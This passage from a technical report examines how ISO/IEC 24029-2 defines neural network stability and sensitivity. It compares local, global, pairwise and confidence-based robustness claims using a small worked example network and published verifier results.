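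The strongest tools combine these techniques. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search and adds integer programming for smaller networks. The runner-up, vibecheck, uses a similar mixture, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Because a false claim is serious, the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict, while it awards 10 for a correct one and none for "unknown".

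Even so, some tools in the competition can report "proved" without a proof. SobolBox, which came twelfth of thirteen, infers this verdict from the network's outputs on sampled inputs, and its developer describes such verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. NNV, which came fifth, can fall back on a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees for some large networks. An assessor therefore needs to know both the tool and the method that produced a verdict.

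### The largest stable domain

When the centre and norm are fixed, the open form has a clear answer, the robustness radius. On the square that extends r in each direction from (2, 1), the second sum is at least 1 − 2r, so it is positive when r is below 0.5. Then f = 2·x2, and its minimum on the square is 2 − 2r, which is above 1. At r = 0.5, the square contains (2, 0.5), where f is exactly 1 and the decision is "no". The radius is therefore 0.5, although the decision does not hold throughout the square of that size.

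Definitions differ on this end point. *When to Trust AI* defines the maximal safe radius as the largest ε at which the decision holds. Strictly, no largest ε exists here, because the decision holds for every ε below 0.5 but not at 0.5. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) also gives a definition based on an infimum, the greatest lower bound of the distances at which robustness fails, which is 0.5 here. The 2018 survey accepts ties, so if "yes" has the score f and "no" always has the score 1, its definition counts even the square at 0.5 as robust.

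Rounding also creates borderline cases in practice. Since 2026, the competition organisers have rerun every reported counterexample on a fixed software installation and required its input to lie exactly within the stated domain. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

A complete verifier can find the radius exactly, an incomplete one gives a lower bound, and any counterexample gives an upper bound. For the example network, the lower bound from interval arithmetic is (3 − 2r) − (1 + 2r) = 2 − 4r, which proves the claim for every r below 0.25. The counterexample (2, 0.4) shows that the radius is at most 0.6. A tool that answers only yes-or-no questions can then narrow the gap by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Ten queries to a complete verifier reduce the gap from 0.35 to less than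 0.0004.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues also wrongly state that every change larger than the upper bound alters the decision. The input (2, 3) is at distance 2 from (2, 1) and still receives "yes". An upper bound means only that at least one input within that distance receives a different decision.

The radius also depends on the norm. Around (0, 2), where f equals x1 + x2, it is 0.5 in the L∞ norm, which limits the change to each coordinate separately, about 0.71 in the L2 norm, which limits straight-line distance, and 1 in the L1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Around (2, 1), the radius is 0.5 in all three norms.

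Part 2, however, calls for the largest stable domain without fixing its centre or shape. Suppose both inputs of the example network lie between 0 and 3. The decision is "yes" exactly where x2 is above 0.5 and x1 + x2 is above 1. If any set can be a domain, the largest stable one is the set of all inputs that receive "yes". Every classifier has such a set for each label, so finding it describes the network but does not test it.

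If the domain has to be a box, with one range per input, there is no single largest one:

| Box | Smallest f | Area | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0.4 to 3, x2 from 0.7 to 3 | 1.1 | 5.98 | yes |
| x1 from 0.5 to 3, x2 from 0.6 to 3 | 1.1 | 6.00 | yes |
| x1 from 0.4 to 3, x2 from 0.6 to 3 | 1.0 | 6.24 | no |

Neither of the stable boxes contains the other, and the smallest box containing both includes the point (0.4, 0.6), where the decision is "no". Measuring size by area would favour boxes whose lower limits are both just above 0.5, with areas approaching 6.25. But an engineer whose system often has x1 near 0.4 would prefer the box whose x1 range starts there. The open form is therefore exact only once somebody has chosen a shape and a measure of size.

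Researchers have tried regions that follow the data more closely than a ball does. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes a region by the set of neurons active in it, which can cover more varied inputs than a ball. An activation pattern alone may be too broad. In the example network, both neurons are active at (2, 1) and (2, 0.4), but the decisions differ. Combining the pattern with a ball addresses this problem.

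Longuet and colleagues built regions of histograms, the inputs to their satellite network, by setting an upper limit for each bar and a permitted range for a weighted sum of the bars. For the highest urgency level of one fault, the region contained every correctly classified histogram in their data, and Marabou proved that the network assigns that class to every input in the region. For the lowest level, the region had to leave out 30 histograms, or 11%. They found no such region for the middle level or for any level of the other fault. Regions of this shape did not separate the classes in those cases, but the network may still be stable there.

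### Regression and the missing threshold

For a network that outputs numbers, ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines the stability criterion only as assessing whether the regression "remains stable on the domain", which is circular. Taken literally, the definition would require a constant output, which the example network produces only where neither neuron is active. The closed form mentions a threshold for the variation, which would allow the output to change somewhat, but the standard gives no value for the threshold and no norm for combining several outputs.

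"Variation" can also mean either the largest difference from the reference output or the difference between the highest and lowest outputs. Within 0.3 of (2, 1), f ranges from 1.4 to 2.6. Since f(2, 1) = 2, the variation is 0.6 by the first measure and 1.2 by the second. With a threshold of 1, the network passes only by the first measure. Researchers usually use the first. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) uses it for a network that locates the centre of a path in a camera image, where no output may change by more than δ if no pixel changes by more than ε.

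Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions of robustness that are common in the literature, all for inputs within ε of a reference input x0:

| Definition | Condition on every such input x | Relation to "stability" in Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the correct class has the highest score | exact for classifiers |
| Strong classification robustness | the probability of the correct class is above η | looser |
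| Standard robustness | the output differs from N(x0) by at most δ | exact once norm and δ are fixed |
| Lipschitz robustness | the output differs from N(x0) by at most L times the distance from x to x0 | looser |

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, because no other class can then have a higher probability. The converse does not hold, because a class can have the highest probability at 40% and still miss the 52% threshold that Casadio and colleagues use. Part 2 requires the decision to stay the same but does not set a minimum confidence, so strong classification robustness is stricter than the standard's wording.

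Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = L·ε, so a Lipschitz result can serve as evidence of stability, even though stability limits the size of the output change and not its ratio to the input change. Around (2, 1), f changes by at most twice the largest change in a coordinate, so L = 2 and ε = 0.3 give δ = 0.6, as above. The reverse fails because an output can jump by a small amount over a tiny distance, which satisfies a fixed δ but requires a very large L. Casadio and colleagues go further and say that some networks with standard robustness are not Lipschitz-robust for any L. This is too strong for ReLU networks, since their slopes are finite and some L always works, but that L can't be determined from ε and δ alone.

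Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other in general. Around (2, 1) with ε = 0.3, the decision does not change, but f can deviate from its reference value by more than δ = 0.5. Around (2, 0.55) with ε = 0.1, f stays within 0.2 of its reference value of 1.1, but it can fall to 0.9, which changes the decision. Standard robustness does guarantee classification robustness if the reference output is far enough from the decision threshold. At (2, 1), f is 1 above the threshold, so a deviation of at most 0.6 cannot change the decision. With several classes, the decision cannot change if the top score leads by more than 2δ, because the top score can fall by at most δ while a rival rises by at most δ.

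The choice of definition can determine the result of an assessment. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing and traffic signs, either normally or with a penalty for violating one of the definitions. They then used Marabou to check 200 test images for each network, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10 on outputs limited to between −100 and 100. The figures are the percentages of images for which each property held.

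| Training | Clothing: classification | Clothing: standard | Signs: classification | Signs: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| strong classification penalty | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| standard penalty | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

The traffic-sign network in the last row is "stable" around 97% of the images under one definition and around 4.5% under the other. A report that cites Part 2 could give either figure, but the lower one is the relevant one because the network is a classifier. No network was Lipschitz robust around any of the images, but the test was severe. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the output can move by at most 1, a tenth of what δ allows.

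Casadio and colleagues advise against both classification definitions because their requirements can conflict. If two reference inputs with different correct labels are less than 2ε apart, their ε-balls overlap, and no network can give the shared inputs both labels. ISO/IEC's condition that the expected answer should be similar across the domain excludes such cases in principle, but assessors who apply one ε to a whole test set do not check this condition.

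The Part 3 draft defines stability more narrowly than Part 2, as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations". One of its examples is invariance under rotations of an image. If the output changes but stays within a certain neighbourhood, the draft treats this as sensitivity. Classification robustness is therefore stability in the draft, but standard robustness with δ above zero is not. Part 2 counts the latter as stability too, so an assessor who cites both parts for a regression network should state the formula.

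### Local stability in an aircraft maintenance model

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) gives an example of a complete stability criterion for regression. Airbus trains networks to replace slow engineering simulations. The networks in this study take 216 loads on an aircraft and predict 81 stresses in its structure. Each load may vary by up to 5% of its value. A predicted stress may change by up to 1 if its magnitude is at most 10, and by up to 5% if it is larger. A reference input passes only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits.

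This is standard robustness with a δ that depends on the output. Structural engineers set the limits, and Part 2 leaves that choice to such experts. Oddly, the allowed change drops abruptly at a predicted stress of 10, from 1 for a prediction of 9.9 to about 0.5 for a prediction of 10.1. Ducoffe and colleagues found that violations occur mostly above 10, and the tighter limit just above that value may contribute.

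A gradient-based attack first searched for counterexamples on 1,000 test inputs. CROWN then tried to verify the remaining inputs, and an exact MILP solver handled those CROWN could not verify.

| Network | Refuted by attack | Proved by CROWN | Proved by MILP | Time, all stages | Time, MILP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained for 2 epochs | 442 | 554 | 4 | 16.6 s | 267 s |
| trained for 500 epochs | 448 | 529 | 23 | 320 s | 1,091 s |

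The pipeline reached an answer in every case, so the method is practical for networks of this size (two hidden layers of 165 neurons). The networks violated the limits on almost half of the test inputs, although Ducoffe and colleagues describe those limits as very permissive. Training for more epochs (passes through the training data) did not help, and they conclude that stability has to be part of the training objective. The tested networks were research prototypes, less mature than the ones Airbus was developing for use.

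The criterion compares each output with the network's own prediction, not with the simulation, so the proof does not establish accuracy, which has to be tested separately.

### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

A network can violate a stability claim without making a mistake. Some handwritten digits look like both a 0 and a 6, and a small change can determine which one they resemble more. If the network then answers "6", the claim that it always answers "0" is false, but a person might well read the digit as a 6 too.

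Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then had other classifiers label the counterexamples it found, using 9 classifiers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They counted a counterexample as a false positive if about 30% of these classifiers agreed with the network's new label. They report rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but each figure matches only one of the configurations tested on that dataset. Over all configurations in their tables, the rates are 5.7% for MNIST (190 of 3,320) and 3.4% for CIFAR-10 (75 of 2,231).

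They then inspected the counterexamples from those two configurations by eye. For MNIST, 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors, and 44 of the 647 supposed errors were acceptable answers. In total, 79 of the 695 counterexamples (11.4%) were acceptable answers, although the paper gives 12.86%. For CIFAR-10, the total was 35 of 615 (5.7%). The panel of classifiers had missed more than half of the acceptable answers on MNIST and more than three quarters on CIFAR-10.

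Afzal and colleagues also changed the query to accept any label that the panel considered plausible for the original image, so that only a label outside that set counted as a counterexample. On the same MNIST network, the share of acceptable answers among the counterexamples fell to 3.2% (22 of 682), and the number of images proved robust rose from 294 to 307. The overall verdict therefore changed little. Most of the counterexamples were real errors, and the network was not robust for about two thirds of the images under either query.

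In Part 2's terms, an acceptable counterexample is a sign that the domain was badly chosen. It contains an input for which c is not the only reasonable answer, so it does not meet ISO/IEC's condition that the expected answer be similar throughout. The assessor can shrink the domain or, as Afzal and colleagues did, allow a set of labels instead of one.

### Two other meanings of "stability"

Control engineers use "stability" to describe how a system behaves over time. An equilibrium is stable in the sense of Lyapunov if a system that starts close enough to it stays close to it. A controller that applies no force to an upright pendulum gives the same output for every input, so it is stable in Part 2's sense, but the pendulum falls over. To keep the pendulum upright, the controller's output has to change with the tilt. Ladner and colleagues list a separate benchmark for Lyapunov stability, with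 80 queries about a network with six inputs and 275 parameters.

In ISO/IEC 24029-2, stability is a property of a trained network, whereas in learning theory it is a property of a training algorithm. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the predictions of the network it produces. An algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same weights would be perfectly stable in the learning theory sense, but the resulting network could still change its decision after a very small change to its input.

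## How far a stability claim reaches: one input, a region, all inputs

A stability proof covers every input in D and none outside it. Two passages in ISO/IEC 24029-2 on how large D should be seem hard to reconcile at first. Clause 5.1 distinguishes local from global properties. It ties a local property to a sample input from the test dataset and notes that the guarantee doesn't extend to other samples. Subclause 5.3.2 requires a stability criterion to hold within a domain, not just for specific examples. Most published proofs concern balls around test inputs, so it is not obvious that they meet this requirement.

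### Proofs around a thousand test inputs

Suppose an assessor proves local robustness around each of 1,000 test images. Whether this meets a stability criterion depends on the domain the assessor has declared.

If the domain is the union of the balls, the proofs meet the criterion because they cover the whole domain. Strictly, the assessor has met 1,000 small criteria, one for each ball, because the expected decision differs from ball to ball. Clause 5.1 supports this reading, since a local property can become a criterion only if a ball can be a domain.

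If the domain is the set of inputs the network will receive in use, the proofs do not meet the criterion, because the balls cover only a subset of the domain, selected with the help of a dataset. Together, 1,000 balls with ε = 0.1 fill at most a fraction of 10^−545 of the space of possible 28-by-28-pixel images with values from 0 to 1. Most of that space is visual noise, so the fraction exaggerates the problem. But a newly written digit will almost certainly differ from every test image by more than 0.1 in some pixel, in which case no proof covers it.

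The second reading fits the rest of Clause 5 better. ISO/IEC recommends specifying a domain that is sufficient for the system to do its task, and a digit reader that worked only within 0.1 of 1,000 known images could not do its task. An assessor can still use the first reading if they fix the balls before running the proofs and name them as the domain in the report. In the aircraft maintenance study, the tools proved one network stable around 558 of 1,000 test inputs. If an assessor then declared the boxes around those 558 inputs to be the domain, the network would pass, and any network proved stable around just one input could pass in the same way.

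According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers would ideally like to understand robustness in all "relevant" balls, but these have no formal characterization, so researchers often use balls around a test set instead. Robustness around the test inputs is useful statistical evidence of robustness around other inputs, but it doesn't prove robustness over the whole domain. For example, if 1,000 test inputs are drawn at random from those the network will receive, and the network is robust around all of them, the assessor can be 95% confident that it is robust around at least 99.7% of future inputs.

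### Two meanings of "global"

In Part 2, a global property gives a guarantee that holds "deterministically over all possible inputs". The example is air traffic collision avoidance, where each input has a physical meaning and an engineer can state its valid range. ISO/IEC notes that this is harder when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean nothing on their own. If D is the set of all valid inputs and Y(x) the set of acceptable outputs for x, the formula is

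for every x in D, N(x) lies in Y(x).

This is an ordinary verification query over a large domain. If Y(x) contained the same single decision everywhere, only a network that always gave that answer would pass, so a useful global property has to allow different answers in different regions. Suppose both inputs of the example network range from 0 to 3. An engineer could require "yes" wherever x1 is at least 0.4 and x2 is at least 0.7, and "no" wherever x2 is at most 0.4. Both requirements hold because f is at least 1.1 in the first region and at most 0.8 in the second. The two regions cover about 80% of the valid inputs. The engineer has specified no answer for the rest, which include the decision boundary.

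Research on global robustness usually compares pairs of inputs instead. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give the general definition:

for every x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x′).

Nobody has to know the right answer anywhere to state this claim, because it requires only that nearby inputs receive the same answer.

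The pairwise formula needs two copies of the network. In a local query, the reference input x0 is known, so the tool can compute class(x0) once and then search over x alone. In the pairwise query, both inputs and their classes are unknown, but a standard query allows only one input and one output. *Reluplex* (2017) describes placing two copies with the same weights side by side and treating them as one network that takes both inputs and returns both outputs. An ordinary query on this combined network can then check that whenever the two inputs are within ε of each other, the two outputs give the same class.

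Doubling the network makes it harder to verify. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the doubled network has up to 2^(2n), which is 16 instead of 4 for the example network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that fewer neurons are always active or always inactive over a large domain than inside a small ball, so the solver also has more cases to check. Their solver could handle several hundred neurons for local robustness but only a few dozen for global robustness.

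### Why the plain pairwise form fails

The example network gives "yes" at (2, 0.51), where f = 1.02, and "no" at (2, 0.49), where f = 0.98. These inputs are 0.02 apart, so the network violates the pairwise formula for every ε of 0.02 or more. For a smaller ε, there are conflicting pairs even closer to (2, 0.5).

Every other classifier that gives at least two answers on a connected domain, such as a box, has the same problem. Any two inputs with different classes can be linked by a chain of inputs inside the domain, each within ε of the next. The class must change somewhere along the chain, so two consecutive inputs have different classes. Therefore, only a network that gives the same answer everywhere on the domain can satisfy the formula.

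The repairs described below require the score to be continuous, though this argument does not. If the score is continuous, two inputs very close together can receive different decisions only when both scores are near the threshold. If the score jumped at the boundary, the scores on both sides could be far from the threshold.

A finite domain avoids the problem only if its members are far enough apart. If sensors record x1 and x2 in multiples of 0.2, no two readings are within 0.1 of each other, so the formula is trivially true for ε = 0.1. It is false for ε = 0.2, because x2 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.6 give different answers when x1 = 2. With 8-bit images, changing one pixel by one brightness level at a time can turn any image into any other, so the formula fails even for the smallest possible change. Leaving a deliberate gap in the domain can also avoid the problem. The engineer's "yes" and "no"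 regions are 0.3 apart, so on a domain consisting of just these two regions, the formula holds for any ε below 0.3.

Katz and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing scores instead of classes. Their version requires every score to change by less than a threshold δ between inputs within ε of each other. In the example network, f never changes by more than 0.6 over a distance of 0.3, so with ε = 0.3 and δ slightly above 0.6, the network passes on any domain. This form suits regression. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that for classifiers it does not capture the property people want, that the decision stays the same.

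### Abstaining near the boundary

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) add an output ⊥, meaning "no answer", which the network can give near the decision boundary. They call the network globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same answer, unless at least one of them receives ⊥.

Deciding when to abstain requires a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the network's scores can change. For the example network, the L = 2 found around (2, 1) holds everywhere. For a guarantee at distance 0.3, it is enough to abstain wherever the decision might change within half of 0.3, which is 0.15. Over that distance f changes by at most 0.3, so the modified network answers "yes" when f is above 1.3, "no" when f is below 0.7, and ⊥ otherwise. Any "yes" input and any "no" input then differ by more than 0.6 in f, so they are more than 0.3 apart.

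An attacker who moves (2, 0.7) to (2, 0.4) lowers f from 1.4 to 0.8, which gives ⊥, but cannot get "no". Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does when the network abstains. The band has to be twice as wide, from 0.4 to 1.6, to ensure that the original network's decision also stays the same within 0.3 of every input that gets an answer.

The separation between classes holds for all inputs by construction, but a network that always abstained would also satisfy the definition. A network's usefulness therefore has to be measured on a sample, and Leino and colleagues measured how often their networks gave a correct, certified answer on test images. With distance measured in the L2 norm, the share was 95.7% for MNIST digits at ε = 0.3 and 62.8% at ε = 1.58. At ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, it was 58.4% for CIFAR-10 and 22.4% for TinyImageNet. The guarantee came with lower ordinary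 accuracy, which was 77.0% for the CIFAR-10 network and 85.7% for one with standard training. Certification is fast because the Lipschitz bound is computed only once. The whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with 2,516 seconds for an older method.

The construction depends on code that computes the bound correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that earlier implementations were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Some of them estimate the bound with power iteration, an approximation that can be too low. Tobler and colleagues wrote and formally verified a replacement, but Murray's later false certificates show that even a formally verified certifier can fail when the program rounds.

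### Requiring confidence

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues left the network as it was and restricted the claim instead:

for every x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, class(x) = class(x′).

Here conf(x) is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. The softmax function computes these probabilities from the scores.

In the example, the distance of f from the threshold of 1 can serve as the measure of confidence. Moving each coordinate by up to 0.3 lowers f by at most 0.6, so every input with f above 1.6 keeps the answer "yes" and is robust at distance 0.3. The required margin cannot be smaller, because f is exactly 1.6 at (2, 0.8), and lowering x2 to 0.5 changes the answer to "no". If softmax receives f and 1 as the scores for "yes" and "no", a margin of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 65%.

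Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the score margin directly and compute the smallest margin at which the claim holds, which they call the minimal globally robust bound. In the example, this bound is 0.6, leaving aside whether a margin of exactly 0.6 counts. Their definition also works for changes in brightness or position, which are closer than a norm to the attributes in Part 2.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that requiring confidence at only one of the two inputs can be too strict. Suppose a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, but after a small change answers "cat" with 60% confidence. If the system rejects every answer below 80%, nobody will act on the "cat" answer. Their symmetric version therefore applies only when the network's confidence exceeds the threshold at both inputs. This is equivalent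 to Leino and colleagues' definition for a network that abstains whenever its confidence is at or below the threshold.

For the example network at distance 0.3, the versions compare as follows.

| Claim about two inputs within 0.3 of each other | When it holds |
|---|---|
| same class | never, if the domain is a box containing both answers |
| same class if one input's score is more than m from the threshold | m ≥ 0.6 |
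| same class if both inputs' scores are more than m from the threshold | m ≥ 0.3 |
| f differs by at most δ | δ ≥ 0.6 |

A claim that applies only above a confidence threshold can be true simply because no input exceeds the threshold. If both inputs of the example network were at most 0.75, f would never exceed 1.5. No "yes" answer would score above the threshold of 1.6, so the claim would be true for "yes" answers without covering any of them. An assessor should therefore report how many realistic inputs exceed the threshold.

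Confidence levels also aren't comparable between networks. Multiplying both scores in the example by 10 changes no decision, but it raises the margin from 0.6 to 6 and the corresponding probability from 65% to 99.8%. With κ = 90% and ε = 0.3, the original network passes and the rescaled one fails.

### What the verifiers have achieved

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues ran the solver Marabou on two copies of each of four networks, which had up to 50 neurons and predicted outcomes such as credit risk. Most queries took less than a minute. The credit network was robust at confidence levels above 75%, and the other three were robust above 50%. The result for those three needs checking, because a network with two outputs always has a confidence of at least 50%, so a threshold of exactly 50% excludes only ties. By the walking argument, a network that is robust at that threshold gives the same answer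 throughout each connected part of its domain.

Their method also replaces softmax with an approximation whose error grows with the number of classes. The error is negligible for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten, which limits the method to networks with few outputs.

Later tools improve mainly by tracking the difference between the two copies. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) links each neuron to its twin through a variable for the difference between them. In the example network with inputs from 0 to 3, interval arithmetic bounds f between −3 and 6 in each copy, so the outputs could differ by as much as 9. If the inputs differ by at most 0.3 per coordinate, each neuron's sum differs by at most 0.6 between the copies, and ReLU never increases a difference. The outputs can therefore differ by at most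 1.2, which is much closer to the true maximum of 0.6.

TwoSafe, the 2026 tool by Athavale and colleagues, also tracks differences. The table gives the lowest confidence level at which TwoSafe proved each claim within two hours, on inputs scaled to between −1 and 1 or to a narrower range.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | One input confident | Both inputs confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| particle classifier (CERN) | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90%, 0.7 s | 80%, 58 s |
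| aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70%, 6,742 s | 60%, 6,914 s |
| activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60%, 1.4 s | 60%, 11 s |
| activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99%, 2.5 s | 90%, 11 s |

The collision avoidance result is closest to the standard's example of a global property, but it covers only part of the input space. Two of the five inputs are limited to intervals of width 0.05, and a third to an interval of width 0.08. This was the only network for which a quick check found no input that reached the required confidence, so the claim might be true only because no input meets that requirement. The activity recognition result is stronger because it covers the whole normalized input space. At ε = 0.01 and 60% confidence, TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric claim in 11 seconds.

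*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* tests larger networks, with 305 to 9,518 neurons, but verifies the weaker claim that an output changes by at most δ. Its tool, SABRE, splits the problem according to the sign of the difference between twin neurons. SABRE and the simpler verifier it runs first together solved 319 of 817 problems, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. For images, the domain was a box extending at most 12/256 of the brightness range from a seed image. The paper calls these claims global because they compare pairs of inputs, but the image claims cover no wider a region than a local proof around one image.

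Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen analysed networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 over the full space of possible images. Within three hours, their tool VHAGaR narrowed the minimal bound to an interval 1.9 wide on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. It also found violations at confidence levels 9.2 times the highest found by sampling from a dataset. Proofs and attacks around test inputs can therefore make a network look much more robust over the whole input space than it is. But many inputs in that space are meaningless noise, so the factor of 9.2 does not measure how the networks would behave on real pictures.

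*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) restricts the claim to meaningful inputs, which it describes with programs that generate them at random. This addresses ISO/IEC's difficulty with pixels, but the guarantee is statistical, so it isn't global in Part 2's sense, which requires a deterministic guarantee.

### Which form the standard requires

Clause 5.1 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 allows properties to be local or global, so the standard does not require a global one. For a classifier, the stability criterion applies to one input at a time, not to pairs of inputs. If an assessor wants to make a global claim, the formula that matches the criterion's wording is "for every x in D, N(x) lies in Y(x)", where D contains all valid inputs and Y(x) is the set of acceptable outputs for x. The correspondence with the standard is exact once someone has fixed the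 valid input ranges and the acceptable outputs.

The plain pairwise formula is very unlikely to be the intended requirement for classifiers, although it could fit the Clause 3 definition of stability, that the output "remains the same when its inputs are changed". Under this formula, no classifier that gives two answers on a connected domain could be fully stable. For regression the pairwise reading is reasonable, because "remains stable on the domain" can mean that nearby inputs give outputs within δ of each other. This reading is exact once ε, δ and the norms are fixed.

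Clause 5 has no equivalent of an abstention band or a confidence threshold. An assessor can't add the threshold by declaring the domain to be "all inputs on which the network is more than 90% confident", because Part 2 characterizes a domain by attributes of the environment, and confidence is a property of the network. That rule would also give two networks different domains, when they are required to be compared on the same one. An assessor can still verify a confidence-based claim, but only as a property outside Clause 5.

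## Sensitivity, Lipschitz bounds and output variation

Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output "varies when its inputs are changed". ISO/IEC recommends sensitivity and stability for different tasks, even though they sound like opposites. Stability suits decisions such as classification, while sensitivity is "especially well-suited" to regression and interpolation, where the output is a number and the question is how much it changes.

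A sensitivity criterion has to state its domain and the thresholds to check. According to ISO/IEC, it usually takes the form of a "threshold of variation over a specific domain of variation of the inputs". Clause 5 also describes a wider sensitivity analysis, which determines how much the output varies and which inputs influence it, and compares the results with existing knowledge of the system. (The influence of single inputs overlaps with relevance, the standard's third property.)

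When an assessor uses this analysis to determine whether a network "stays bounded", the analysis has to cover a domain. The claim also needs a numerical threshold, because without one it is trivially true for ReLU networks, whose outputs are always finite on a box of finite size.

### Four measures of variation

The standard doesn't say how to measure "variation". Around (2, 1), where each coordinate may move by up to 0.3, the example network computes f = 2·x2. A second network, g(x1, x2) = 2 + ReLU(20·x2 − 25.6), also outputs 2 at (2, 1), but its output stays at 2 until x2 reaches 1.28 and then rises with slope 20.

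| Measure | What it compares | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| deviation | each output with the output at (2, 1) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| output width | the highest output with the lowest | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Lipschitz constant | the output change with the input change, as a ratio | 2 | 20 |
| variance | each output with the average output, squared and averaged | 0.12 | 0.0017 |

For the Lipschitz constants here, the input distance is the largest change in any coordinate. The variances are for inputs spread evenly over the square. For f, x2 has a variance of 0.6²/12 = 0.03, and doubling x2 multiplies the variance by four, to 0.12.

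The function g is less sensitive than f by three of the measures, but its Lipschitz constant is ten times as large. Only g would meet a deviation threshold of 0.5, and only f would meet a Lipschitz threshold of 5.

Output width fits the standard's phrase best, because the phrase names a domain and a threshold but no reference input. As a formula, the criterion is

for every x and x′ in D, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

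Although the formula compares two inputs, a tool needs only one copy of the network to check it. For example, if the tool proves that f lies between 1.4 and 2.6 everywhere in D, then the width is at most 1.2. The correspondence is exact once someone has fixed δ and, for a network with several outputs, a norm for combining them. Deviation is a natural alternative if the domain has an obvious centre, such as the normal reading of a sensor. The width is between one and two times the deviation, so a result for one gives a rough result for the other.

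The phrase "domain of variation of the inputs" is ambiguous. It could mean the set of possible inputs or the amount by which an input may change. If both inputs of the example network range from 0 to 3, f takes every value from 0 to 6, a range of width 6. If each coordinate of an input in that set may change by at most 0.3, f changes by at most 0.6. An assessor who reports a sensitivity result should state both the set of inputs and any limit on the change.

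A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output varies rather than how much, so it corresponds to the phrase only loosely. It does imply a limit on the width, because any two inputs in the square are at most 0.6 apart. A constant of 2 therefore keeps the width of f to at most 1.2. However, g has a small width and a large constant, so a small width does not imply a small constant.

Variance is the worst match, even though ISO/IEC uses the word in its description of sensitivity analysis. Variance depends on probabilities, and a domain in Part 2 is a set without them. If x2 were always either 0.7 or 1.3, with equal chances, the variance of f would be 0.36 instead of 0.12. Variance-based sensitivity analysis, which engineers often use to divide the variance among the inputs, would attribute all of f's variance to x2. A small variance also does not rule out a large change, since the output of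 g has a standard deviation of about 0.04 but can change by 0.4.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, raised the same objection to earlier work that defined sensitivity as an expected deviation. They argue that such averages help with training and choosing an architecture but cannot support a sound safety proof. They instead define "maximum sensitivity" as the largest output deviation that any disturbance up to a given size can cause around one input. For the input (2, 1) and disturbances of up to 0.3, the maximum sensitivity is the 0.6 in the table.

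The algorithm by Xiang and colleagues works through the network one layer at a time. It finds the largest deviation of any neuron in a layer and uses that as the maximum disturbance of every input to the next layer. In the example, each neuron's output can deviate by 0.6. The algorithm allows the two outputs to deviate in opposite directions, and the output layer subtracts the second from the first, so the result is 1.2, twice the true value. Xiang and colleagues present this result as the maximum sensitivity of the whole network, but it is an upper bound, which is safe to use because overestimating the sensitivity can't cause a violation to be missed.

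A larger domain can be covered by dividing it into small cubes, running the network at the centre of each and extending each output by the maximum sensitivity in every direction. If the domain has sides of length 1 and the cubes have sides of 0.1, this takes 100,000 runs for five inputs and a million for six, so the method suits only networks with few inputs.

### Bounding a Lipschitz constant

Clause 5 of Part 2 does not mention Lipschitz constants. Clause 6 lists Fast-Lip, a method that bounds them, among the verification techniques for piecewise linear networks, but the standard does not link these constants to sensitivity. Researchers routinely make that link. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes the Lipschitz property as a direct measure of sensitivity to changes in the input.

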